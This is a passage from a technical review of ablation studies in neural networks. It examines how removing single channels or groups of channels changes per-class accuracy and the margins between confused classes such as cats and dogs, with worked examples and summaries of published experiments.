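Overall accuracy can hide a large change in one class because it averages over all classes. If 1 of 365 equally large classes loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points. Removing the bed channel lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, so the changes in all classes add up to about −73 points, though the true sum could be anywhere from about −37 to −110 because the published accuracies are rounded. "Youth hostel" and "bedroom" alone account for −38 points. Averaging is therefore enough to explain the small overall fall, even if no class improved.

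Zhou and colleagues report that a few classes improved slightly after each ablation, but they saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit, and they did not list the classes. Later papers describe these gains as if they balanced the losses, which the original results don't show. For instance, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) calls them "compensatory".

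Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, give more direct evidence that the same ablation can help some classes and hurt others. They removed single units, not channels, from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. Most removals slightly raised the loss. However, in one AlexNet layer of 4,096 units, 597 units were more selective than the median and lowered the total loss when removed. Removing one of these typically raised the loss on the unit's preferred category and lowered it on the others.

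The improvement on the other categories is partly a result of how Kanda and colleagues chose the units, since the total could hardly have improved without it. The decline on the preferred category is more informative. The typical changes were well under a thousandth of a percent, and the loss can fall without any prediction changing. For example, removing a unit that supports "dog" can raise the probability of "cat" on cat images that the network already classified correctly. They also tested only the five best-recognised images in each category, which probably excluded most images near the border between two classes.

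In a confused pair, gains and losses can cancel exactly. Take again the invented classifier that calls 110 of 1,000 cats dogs and 60 of 1,000 dogs cats. Suppose that removing a channel flips 40 of the misclassified cats to "cat", but also flips 40 of the correctly classified dogs to "cat":

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats classified correctly | 850 | 890 |
| Dogs classified correctly | 900 | 860 |
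| Accuracy on the pair | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Cats called dogs | 110 | 70 |
| Dogs called cats | 60 | 100 |
| Directional confusion | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The ablation has reversed the direction of the confusion without changing the accuracy. A search that ranks channels by their effect on overall accuracy would put this channel last, even though it might be the one a researcher wants for moving decisions from "dog" to "cat".

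### Units that matter to many classes, to one or to none

Meyes and colleagues found a wide range of effects in a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network had an accuracy of 94.6%. These are four of the units in the first hidden layer:

| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each; 6 and 8 by about 30 |
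| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Hardly any |

Unit 19 is the easiest to interpret because nearly all the damage from removing it falls on the digit 1, but removing unit 12 does almost four times as much damage overall. Three other units had as little effect as unit 6. The large falls in accuracy are probably due to the network's small size, since each unit is a twentieth of its layer. Zhou and colleagues saw no comparable falls in overall accuracy in their much larger networks.

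The pattern also differed between networks. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same design and found that recognition of the digits 1 and 4 tended to depend heavily on certain units, while recognition of the digit 2 was spread more evenly across units, but individual networks often departed from this average. A channel that steers one classifier between cats and dogs may therefore have no counterpart in another with the same architecture and training data.

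A follow-up used three small convolutional networks. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, defined an "ablation effect selectivity", which has the same form as the selectivity index but uses changes in accuracy instead of activations:

$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{others}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{others}}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the highest change in accuracy for any class and $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ is the average change for the rest. This is closer to what a steering experiment needs, because it measures an effect. But it becomes hard to read when some classes gain and others lose. If one class gains 5 points and the others lose 4 on average, the index is 9/1 = 9, and if they lose 4.9 it jumps to 99. For a confused pair, it is simpler to report the two error rates.

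The follow-up also found that the units most active on a class were often not the ones most selective for it. It concluded that a unit's activity, its selectivity and the damage from removing it are each insufficient alone to show how important the unit is.

### Whether training needs selective channels

Leavitt and Morcos objected to ablation because it removes a unit from a network that learned with that unit present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. A network trained differently might have done as well without them. A small effect can also mislead if other units duplicate the one removed.

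They therefore changed the training instead, by adding a term for selectivity to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI} .$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index of the network's channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity during training, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 could lose about 95% of its selectivity with only about a 2% drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

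The penalty applies only to individual channels, so a network might have passed this test by shifting its selectivity into combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew.

The objection to ablation matters less when steering a finished classifier, because the aim is to change what this network does now, and ablation measures that directly. The results are still a warning, because a network that can classify well with almost no selective channels may separate cats from dogs through small differences in many channels, and there may be no "dog channel" to remove.

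Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why selective channels appear if a trained network can do without most of them. They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive modules of layers during the first epoch. It dropped within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

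They then ablated channels at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, this tended to do more damage early in training than later, although the trend was less clear in the second module. Even early in training, removing random channels from these modules did more damage than removing selective ones. In the last module, however, removing selective channels did more damage throughout training than removing random ones.

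The same group also applied a strong selectivity penalty ($\alpha$ = −20) to the first three modules. The network was clearly less accurate when the penalty applied from the start, but almost as accurate as normal when it began after the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective channels in a finished network are left over from a brief period when training relied on them. Later training may partly make up for the loss of this period, since networks slowly recovered when the penalty ended after a few epochs. A weak penalty of −1 from the start made little difference, which fits the earlier results of Leavitt and Morcos.

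A channel that responds strongly to dogs is a better candidate for removal if it is in the last module of ResNet-50 than if it is in the middle of the network, where it may have little influence on the final decision.

### Where the lost predictions go

When removing the bed channel lowers accuracy on "bedroom" by 15 points, the network classifies about 30 fewer of that class's 200 photographs correctly. The accuracy figures don't show whether it now labels the newly misclassified photographs as hotel rooms, living rooms or something unrelated. Labeling them as hotel rooms would not raise the accuracy of "hotel room", because a class's accuracy counts only its own images. Most of the single-unit studies report these accuracies without examining which classes the misclassified images move to.

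Even per-class accuracy can therefore miss a change in a confused pair. If an ablation moved 40 cats from "dog" to "deer", directional confusion (the rate at which the classifier calls cats dogs) would fall by 0.04 and appear to improve, but cat accuracy would stay the same because those cats would still be misclassified.

An early exception is *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016), which lists the labels a classifier gave to example photographs as damage to the network increased. With moderate damage, the wrong labels for a green pepper still made some sense. For a photograph of several vegetables, the first wrong labels were also produce or other round objects. These are only two images, and the damage was spread across the network, but they suggest that a damaged classifier may mistake an image for similar classes first and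 unrelated ones later.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that an audio model got better at recognising country and pop after the removal of 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz. According to the paper, the model had relied too much on these neurons, which had caused some of its earlier mistakes. The neurons were removed as a group and from a different kind of model, so the result only hints at what removing a single channel from an image classifier might do.

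Newer work also measures changes that accuracy misses. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often an ablation changes the predicted class, and how the gap between the true class and its strongest competitor changes:

$$\text{gap} = z_{\text{true}} - \max_{k \neq \text{true}} z_k ,$$

with $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, as before. This can detect a shift that is too small to change the prediction. But the strongest competitor may not be the same class before and after the ablation. Suppose a cat photograph has logits of 5.0 for cat, 4.8 for dog and 4.0 for deer, and an ablation changes them to 4.6, 3.9 and 4.5. The gap to the strongest competitor shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, which looks like damage. The gap between cat and dog has grown from 0.2 to 0.7. To detect this, a researcher has to choose the rival class in advance and follow its logit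 on every image.

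## Why one channel gives unstable results and a group steadier ones

Take a photograph of a cat that a classifier calls a dog. Its margin is the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. If the network computes its logits as weighted sums of the averaged last-layer channels, the margin is such a sum too:

$$m = (b_{\text{dog}} - b_{\text{cat}}) + \sum_c d_c\,a_c , \qquad d_c = w_{\text{dog},c} - w_{\text{cat},c} .$$

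The symbols $a_c$, $w$ and $b$ again stand for average activations, final weights and biases. Each channel adds $d_c\,a_c$ to the margin, so zeroing a set $S$ of channels takes those terms away:

$$m_S = m - \sum_{c \in S} d_c\,a_c .$$

The prediction flips from dog to cat if the removed sum is larger than $m$ and no third class ends up above "cat". For the class "deer", the second condition is

$$z_{\text{deer}} - \sum_{c \in S} w_{\text{deer},c}\,a_c \;<\; z_{\text{cat}} - \sum_{c \in S} w_{\text{cat},c}\,a_c .$$

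If the margin is 0.8 and the largest single term is 0.3, ablating one channel cannot change the predicted class, but ablating three or four together might.

Single terms are probably small in large networks, because many channels share the evidence for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet when each class could use only some of the 2,048 averaged channels in the last layer. Accuracy was 74.0% with all the channels, 58.5% with only the ten that had the largest weights for each class, and 55.2% without those ten. The ten channels differed between classes, whereas ablation removes the same channels for every class. Still, the network classified more than half of the images correctly without each class's ten strongest channels, so losing one channel will usually matter little.

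Wong and colleagues also fitted a new last layer to the same channels, with a penalty that left only 20 to 30 of them per class. Removing each class's top ten channels cut this layer's accuracy from 72.2% to 10.8%. One channel could therefore matter much more in a network with a sparse last layer.

### Which way a channel pushes

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of $d_c\,a_c$ depends only on the weights. If $d_c$ is positive, zeroing the channel lowers the margin on every image where the channel is active, in proportion to its activation. With $d_c = 0.5$, the margin falls by 0.6 on a cat image where the activation is 1.2 and by 0.05 on one where it is 0.1. If the first image changes class and the second doesn't, a researcher may think the channel's effect is erratic, although zeroing it lowered both margins.

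Replacing the channel with its average $\bar a_c$ over a reference set, instead of zeroing it, can raise the margin. The margin then changes by $d_c\,(\bar a_c - a_c)$, which is positive for any image that activates the channel less than average. Suppose $d_c$ is 0.5, the average is 1.0 and a cat image activates the channel at 0.6. Zeroing the channel lowers this image's margin by 0.30, but mean replacement raises it by 0.20 and makes the network more confident in "dog".

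Replacing a channel that carries evidence for dogs with its mean will often push a typical cat toward "dog". If cats activate the channel at 0.5 on average and dogs at 1.5, the mean over a reference set with equal numbers of both is 1.0, so the replacement raises the average cat's activation. Misclassified cats may be an exception, since a high activation on this channel could be why they were misclassified. Over the whole reference set, the shifts in activation average exactly zero.

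In earlier layers, setting a channel to zero can still raise the margin on some images and lower it on others. Suppose an early channel has an activation of 1 and feeds two later channels, "muzzle" and "whisker", each with a weight of 1. The muzzle channel raises the margin by 0.5 per unit of activation, and the whisker channel lowers it by the same amount.

| | Other inputs to "muzzle" | Other inputs to "whisker" | Effect of zeroing the early channel |
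|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0.5 | −2 | Muzzle falls from 1.5 to 0.5, whisker stays at 0: margin falls by 0.5 |
| Second cat | −2 | 0.5 | Muzzle stays at 0, whisker falls from 1.5 to 0.5: margin rises by 0.5 |

The early channel is equally active on both cats, but its effect differs because the ReLU shuts off a different later channel in each case. Real networks have hundreds of such routes between an early channel and the logits, so we should expect some variation in the direction of the effect.

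### One channel against sixteen

How much a group helps depends on the average effect of its channels, how much that effect varies and whether the channels vary together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that zeroing one earlier-layer channel lowers the margin of misclassified cats by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Suppose also that every such cat has a margin of 0.8, that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the effects of several channels add up. For $n$ channels with average effect $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the total effect $T$ has

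$$\operatorname{E}[T] = n\mu , \qquad \operatorname{Var}(T) = n\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big] .$$

The share of images that move the wrong way is the probability that $T$ is below zero. The share that flips is the probability that $T$ is above 0.8, provided no third class has the highest score.

| Channels removed | Average shift | Standard deviation | Wrong way | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
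| One | 0.15 | 0.30 | 31% | 1.5% |
| Sixteen, independent | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2% | 91% |
| Sixteen, correlation 0.2 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 16% | 75% |
| Sixteen, correlation 1 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 31% | 63% |

With 16 independent channels, the average shift grows 16-fold but the standard deviation only 4-fold, because when one channel pushes an image the wrong way, most of the others usually don't. A correlation of 0.2 between channels doubles that standard deviation. About 13% of images will still move the wrong way no matter how many channels with this correlation the researcher adds.

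*The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) describes the same limit for neurons in the brain. When neurons share part of their variability, each additional one adds less information, and a fully correlated population carries no more information than a single neuron. The last row of the table shows the equivalent case for ablation, where 31% of images go the wrong way, the same as with one channel.

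That row also separates two benefits of using a group. Sixteen identical channels flip 63% of the images because they push 16 times as hard. Only the further rise to 91% comes from the channels' errors averaging out. A higher flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a group is steadier, and the share of images whose margin moves the wrong way is more informative.

Removing more channels doesn't make steering more reliable if the group is badly chosen. If the average effect per channel is zero, half of the images move the wrong way whether the researcher removes one channel or sixteen. If the average is slightly negative, say −0.05, the share of wrong-way images rises from 57% for one channel to 75% for sixteen independent ones. The share of flips still rises from 0.2% to 9%, because the larger spread carries a few images across the border. Counting only corrected cats would therefore make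 the larger group look better, which is one reason to compare a chosen group with random ones of the same size.

A strong, consistent shift toward "cat" can also make the classifier mislabel real dogs. If ablating the sixteen independent channels had the same effect on correctly classified dogs with a margin of 2.0, the classifier would label 63% of them as cats, while ablating one channel would change almost none. A useful group has to shift the scores of misclassified cats more than those of real dogs, and the variance formula doesn't ensure that.

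### Channels that stand in for each other

The calculation assumes that the effect of removing a group of channels is the sum of the effects of removing each one. This is exactly true for margins when all the channels are in the last layer, even if some are duplicates. If two identical channels each add 0.5 to the margin, removing one lowers it by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1.0.

In earlier layers, a duplicate channel can completely hide the effect of removing the other. Suppose a later part of the network outputs the sum of two channels, capped at 1, which two ReLU units can compute. If both channels have an activation of 1, the output is 1. Removing either channel leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tests the channels one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

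Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively for this reason, and their CIFAR-10 networks show how much redundancy a layer can have. In the fourth hidden layer, of 500 neurons, they had to remove roughly the 250 highest-ranked ones before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

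A group in a layer like the fourth might therefore have to be very large before it had any effect. Amjad and colleagues left open whether their results extend to convolutional networks, but there are signs of similar redundancy there. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters with similar weights. Raising the share of filters removed from 10% to 25% did clearly more damage in some layers but made hardly any difference in the one they number 40. They suggest that other filters, in the same layer or elsewhere, represent the same features as the removed ones. In later work on small convolutional networks, they averaged over 100 random selections of units and again found that removing the smaller shares of a layer changed accuracy only marginally.

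Ranking channels by their individual responses can go wrong in two ways. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons with identical outputs, which both get a high score although the network needs only one. They also describe two on–off neurons that determine the class together but give no information about it individually. For instance, the image might be a dog exactly when only one of them is on. Both neurons would get a score of zero, but ablating either would ruin the classification. Measuring the effect of ablating each neuron alone would catch this pair but miss the duplicates.

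Meyes and colleagues tested directly for redundancy in their small digit classifier by comparing the effects of removing pairs of units together and separately. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had still recognised with only one of them removed. Joint removal could also help more than the separate removals combined. Removing units 5 and 10 together improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for removing each alone.

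Accuracy can behave this way even without the redundancy they infer from such results. If an image has a margin of 0.8 and removing either of two channels lowers it by 0.5, neither removal changes the prediction alone, but removing both does, even though their effects on the margin just add up. Measuring the margins would show which explanation is right.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests the language model GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. It removes attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measures the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one. The intact margin was 2.57. Removing the three main heads for the task lowered it by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing all eleven main and backup heads together lowered it by 1.30, although the effects of removing each one separately added up to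 only 0.67. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects, so the extra effect for the main and backup heads reflects real redundancy.

Image classifiers don't have these heads, but the result suggests measuring the remaining channels again after removing the strongest ones. A backup channel may only show its effect once the channel it duplicates is gone.

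### Channels that serve unrelated classes

A channel can also be unpredictable because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one thing. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

The first of the test's two steps is to look for channels that are relevant to at least two classes. A channel's relevance to a class on a given image is its activation times the gradient of the class's logit (the rate at which the logit changes with that activation), summed over all positions. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the layer's total relevance on more than 75% of the class's training images.

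A channel can pass this step for a harmless reason, such as responding to a feature that several dog breeds share. Hesse and colleagues therefore look one layer back. For each of the two classes, they list how much every channel of the previous layer contributes to the channel in question, averaged over the class's images. They then compare the two lists $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the cosine similarity

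$$S_{\cos}(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\lVert r_1\rVert\,\lVert r_2\rVert} ,$$

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. A value below 0.5 counts as polysemantic. Channel 1660 scored 0.47, so it only just qualifies. The threshold was a judgement call, based on a plot in which almost all class pairs below 0.5 had unrelated meanings.

They then split the channel without changing the network's output. They replace it with three copies whose incoming weights differ. The "clock" copy loses the weights from earlier channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the "cauliflower" copy loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the weights that belong clearly to neither, so adding them up would count these shared weights twice. The remaining copy has only the shared weights, and the network subtracts it:

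$$\text{original} = \text{clock copy} + \text{cauliflower copy} - \text{shared copy} .$$

Across all the polysemantic channels in the layer, the new channels' activations were 114% and 125% of the original on images of their own class, and −9% and −21% on images of the other class. The split seems to work well by this measure, but Hesse and colleagues did not ablate the new channels.

A mixed channel causes two problems for steering. Removing channel 1660 to change decisions about clocks would also remove evidence for cauliflowers. And if a channel responds to both dogs' muzzles and some unrelated object, its effect on a cat photograph depends partly on whether that object is in the background.

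The test is less useful for the confused pair. Cats and dogs probably activate a "fur" channel through much the same earlier channels, so the similarity would be high and the channel would count as having a single meaning. Channels like this make cats and dogs hard to separate. Splitting may therefore do little to protect dogs from an intervention on cats, even though it can protect cauliflowers from an intervention on clocks.

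*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that splitting units can reduce unwanted effects. Its method needs no class labels. It collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, groups them by which earlier units caused the activation, and gives each group its own subunit. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the model's output stays the same. The researchers then tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from a vision-language model's captions for photographs. At several levels of success in removing the object, intervening on subunits kept more of the rest of the caption than intervening on the original neurons. This supports the idea that mixed units spread the effects of an intervention. However, the researchers pushed the subunits to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than zeroing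 them.

### How much of a group is needed

The case for groups so far rests on arithmetic and examples of redundancy, which do not show that a group of twelve or sixteen needs all of its members. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this directly in four small language models by measuring the effect of all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of a group of 12 neurons, including the empty one.

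The main experiment uses questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. The margin is the logit of "Scar" minus that of "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. A flip means "Simba" now has the higher logit. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons in the same way never caused a flip.

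| Model | Questions flipped by the full group | Smallest flipping subset, median | One neuron was enough | Flipped questions with two separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 neurons | 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 neurons | 3 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. A single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Showing that a group can flip an answer therefore does not show that it is the only group that can, or that the model depends on it as a unit.

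Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after looking at some of the data. But the same pattern would appear if the channels' effects simply added up. Suppose ablating each of 12 channels lowers the margin by 0.25. With a margin of 0.8, any four of them flip the image, so the group contains three separate flipping subsets. With a margin of 1.6, it takes seven channels to flip the image, and two separate subsets of that size would need 14.

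Single-neuron effects in the experiment did roughly add up. Their sum explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although a subset's effect was typically about 20% smaller than the sum. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by contrast, the group's effect was almost twice the sum. This may be because Yavuz picked neurons with strong measured or estimated individual effects, which tends to leave out backups that have no effect until another neuron is removed.

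The results are weaker evidence about steadiness, because each group was chosen for one question, whereas a steering group has to work on many cat images. When Yavuz reworded a question, the strongest subsets largely remained the strongest. But on other questions, the same neurons typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with 152% to 189% on the questions they were chosen for. If image classifiers behave similarly, channels chosen for a single misclassified cat may have little effect on another, so a researcher would have to choose them using many images.

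A group can also look steady because zeroing it removes a constant that the model relies on. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 chosen neurons lowered the margin by 27%, zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. But the margin barely moved when Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. These activations were nearly constant, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53, and there was no sign that zeroing them removed information about the particular question.

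The equivalent in the last layer of an image classifier is a channel that is about equally active on every image. Zeroing it subtracts nearly the same amount from every margin, just as changing the bias would. This could correct a general lean toward "dog" with very stable results, but it would not remove misleading evidence from the cat images where that is needed. Replacing the channel's values with those from other images would reveal this, because the effect would almost vanish.

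Other parts of the study apply less directly to image classifiers. Each neuron is a single number at the last word of a question, while a channel is a grid of activations over the whole image. The main experiment also inserted evidence for the rival answer, which is like copying activations from a dog image into a cat image. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and it flips answers more easily than removal does. When Yavuz instead zeroed a separate group of neurons chosen for that purpose, the "Simba"-type answers gained less, and one answer changed to something other than the two being compared. Asked for the birth country of the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, Qwen3-1.7B switched from "Italy" to "France" rather than to "Leonardo", the intermediate step. Measuring only the margin between two chosen answers would miss such a change.

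The method is easier to apply to an image classifier than to a language model, at least in the last layer. The channels' effects on a logit add up exactly in that layer, so a researcher can compute them from stored activations and weights without running the network again. Testing every subset of 12 channels on 110 misclassified cat images takes about 450,000 short sums, and the researcher can repeat the calculation for the other logits to check whether a third class would win. In earlier layers, each subset needs its own forward pass through the rest of the network.

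## Removing groups chosen by what they respond to

A researcher could try to steer a classifier away from "dog" by running many dog photographs through the network and removing the channels that respond most strongly. This is the simplest way to choose a group because it needs only stored activations and no trial ablations. The effects of removing such groups have ranged from no change to a loss of more than 50 percentage points in the affected classes.

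A "strong response" to a class can mean high activation on that class or selectivity for it. A channel that averages 5.0 on dogs and 4.8 on everything else is very active on dogs but barely selective for them. One that averages 0.2 on dogs and zero on everything else responds only to dogs, but so weakly that removing it may change nothing.

### Selectivity and activity in AlexNet

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted units by both properties. They ran 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes through AlexNet. For each class and layer, they computed every unit's average activation on the class, $\mu_{\text{in}}$, and on a random selection of other classes, $\mu_{\text{out}}$. Apart from constant factors, their two measures are

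$$\text{selectivity} = \mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}} , \qquad \text{magnitude} = \mu_{\text{in}} + \mu_{\text{out}} .$$

Unlike the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, this difference is not divided by the total, so a barely active unit cannot get a high score.

Hayne and colleagues then split each layer into four equal strips by selectivity and each strip into four equal cells by magnitude, giving 16 cells. They zeroed one cell at a time and measured the "rank deficit", which is how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes, averaged over the images of that class. Every cell in a layer has the same number of units (256 in a layer of 4,096), so the number of units removed cannot explain why one cell matters more than another.

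Removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active generally did far more damage than removing those in neighbouring cells, but the amount varied a lot between classes. Ablating this cell in the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a small bird, ablating a cell in any layer caused a drop of no more than 60 places, and the most damaging cell was in the penultimate layer. Always removing the top cell of the same layer would therefore give very uneven results.

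Hayne and colleagues compared these results with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of some units to test whether they carry information about a class. Probes worked well both on units that responded more to the class than to others and on units that responded less to it, but removing the units that responded less did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

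Removing those units probably had little effect because they were already nearly silent on the class. Suppose a channel averages 1.5 on dogs and 0.1 on cats. A probe can use its low activation to help identify cats, but zeroing the channel on a typical cat photograph changes its activation by only 0.1. Removing selective units with low activity probably has little effect for the same reason. A probe also learns its own weights, so the units it uses may have weights close to zero in the network.

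Hayne and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and damage. Ranking units by selectivity alone mixes a few that matter a lot with many that hardly matter.

They repeated the experiment with eight classes in VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Removing the most selective and most active cell did the most damage in all three networks. In VGG16, as in AlexNet, few other cells mattered much. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, several other cells also mattered, and in MobileNetV2 these were consistently the highly active ones.

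The paper suggests that batch normalisation may spread class information over more units. It lists VGG16 among the networks that use batch normalisation, which doesn't fit the result, but the standard VGG16 doesn't use it and ResNet101 does. The explanation may therefore be right despite this apparent error.

Rank deficits are a poor measure for a confused pair. When a classifier labels a cat as a dog, "cat" is often in second place, so correcting the mistake moves "cat" up by one place. A single photograph whose correct class falls 300 places would cancel out 300 such corrections. The measure also doesn't show which classes moved above the correct one.

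### Units selective for faces, scenes, bodies and words

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found much larger losses. They used a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. The training method, Barlow Twins, trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph, while keeping the output numbers from duplicating each other.

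They chose units with a "localizer", a procedure that neuroscientists use to find face-selective areas in the brain. The localizer used 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the five other kinds of image. The units showed the same preferences on a separate set of 400 colour images.

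In this study, a unit in a convolutional layer is one activation at one position, not a whole channel. A lesion (the paper's word for ablation) could therefore disable a filter in the middle of the image, where the faces may have been, but not at the edges.

A network trained without labels does not output class scores, so Prince and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of it to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 61.5% of images. They then zeroed all face-selective units in all seven ReLU layers at once, without retraining, and did the same for the other three categories.

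| Units removed | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds; objects often pictured with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle" |
| Body-selective | Animals and clothing |
| Scene-selective | Certain places and large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects; "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" |

The face lesion lowered top-5 accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes it hurt most, while the scene lesion raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used half of each class's 50 validation images to pick the ten classes and the other half to measure the losses, so the large fall isn't just the result of picking classes that did badly by chance. The 2.4-point gain is about six of 250 photographs and may well be noise.

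Classes that had activated a group of units more strongly before the lesion also tended to lose more accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57 across the 1,000 classes. Activation therefore accounts for roughly a third of the variation in losses. When Prince and colleagues removed random groups with the same number of units in each layer, the correlation dropped to almost zero and no classes stood out.

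Several differences from the earlier experiments could explain the stronger effect. The groups were large, with 35.7% of the units in the first fully connected layer selective for one of the four categories. The lesions also covered seven layers, so units in later layers were less able to compensate for those lost earlier. Removing only the face-selective units of the first five layers sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces.

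Two smaller lesions help separate these explanations. Removing face-selective units from the sixth layer alone gave a correlation of −0.60, and removing only the top 1% in each layer gave −0.54. Predicting which classes lose the most therefore doesn't require removing large groups. A loss of 53 points may still require it, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the losses.

The kind of category probably matters too. Faces differ from scenes in many ways, so a network can have many units that separate the two and affect the output in similar ways, but two confused classes differ in far fewer ways. The face lesion harmed the classification of several dog breeds together, so a group that responds to dogs' faces is unlikely to help much in telling a husky from a malamute.

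Top-5 accuracy also could not reveal a change between two breeds. If "husky" and "malamute" have the two highest scores on a photograph and the lesion swaps their order, the predicted class changes but both remain in the top five.

### Channels that users marked as misleading

A person might do better than a fixed rule by looking at what each channel responds to and picking those that seem to mislead the network. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) tried this in *ChannelExplorer*, using an interactive tool of the same name. The tool shows a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image, where darker cells mean stronger responses. By default, it sorts the channels by how much their responses differ between the loaded classes, with the largest differences at the top.

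Nine graduate students used the tool to examine the classifier InceptionV3 on 25 photographs, five each of great white sharks, tiger sharks, Persian cats, Egyptian cats and African hunting dogs. After one of the researchers explained how channels contribute, the students marked channels that seemed to activate wrongly. All the students chose channels from the bottom half of the heatmap. The researchers removed every marked channel, and the model's performance did not change.

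This was a very small test. Marking channels was one of four tasks in a one-hour session, and the paper gives neither the number of channels removed nor the scores before and after. Removing the channels should have improved the classifier's performance if they had been causing errors, so the result suggests that they were mostly irrelevant.

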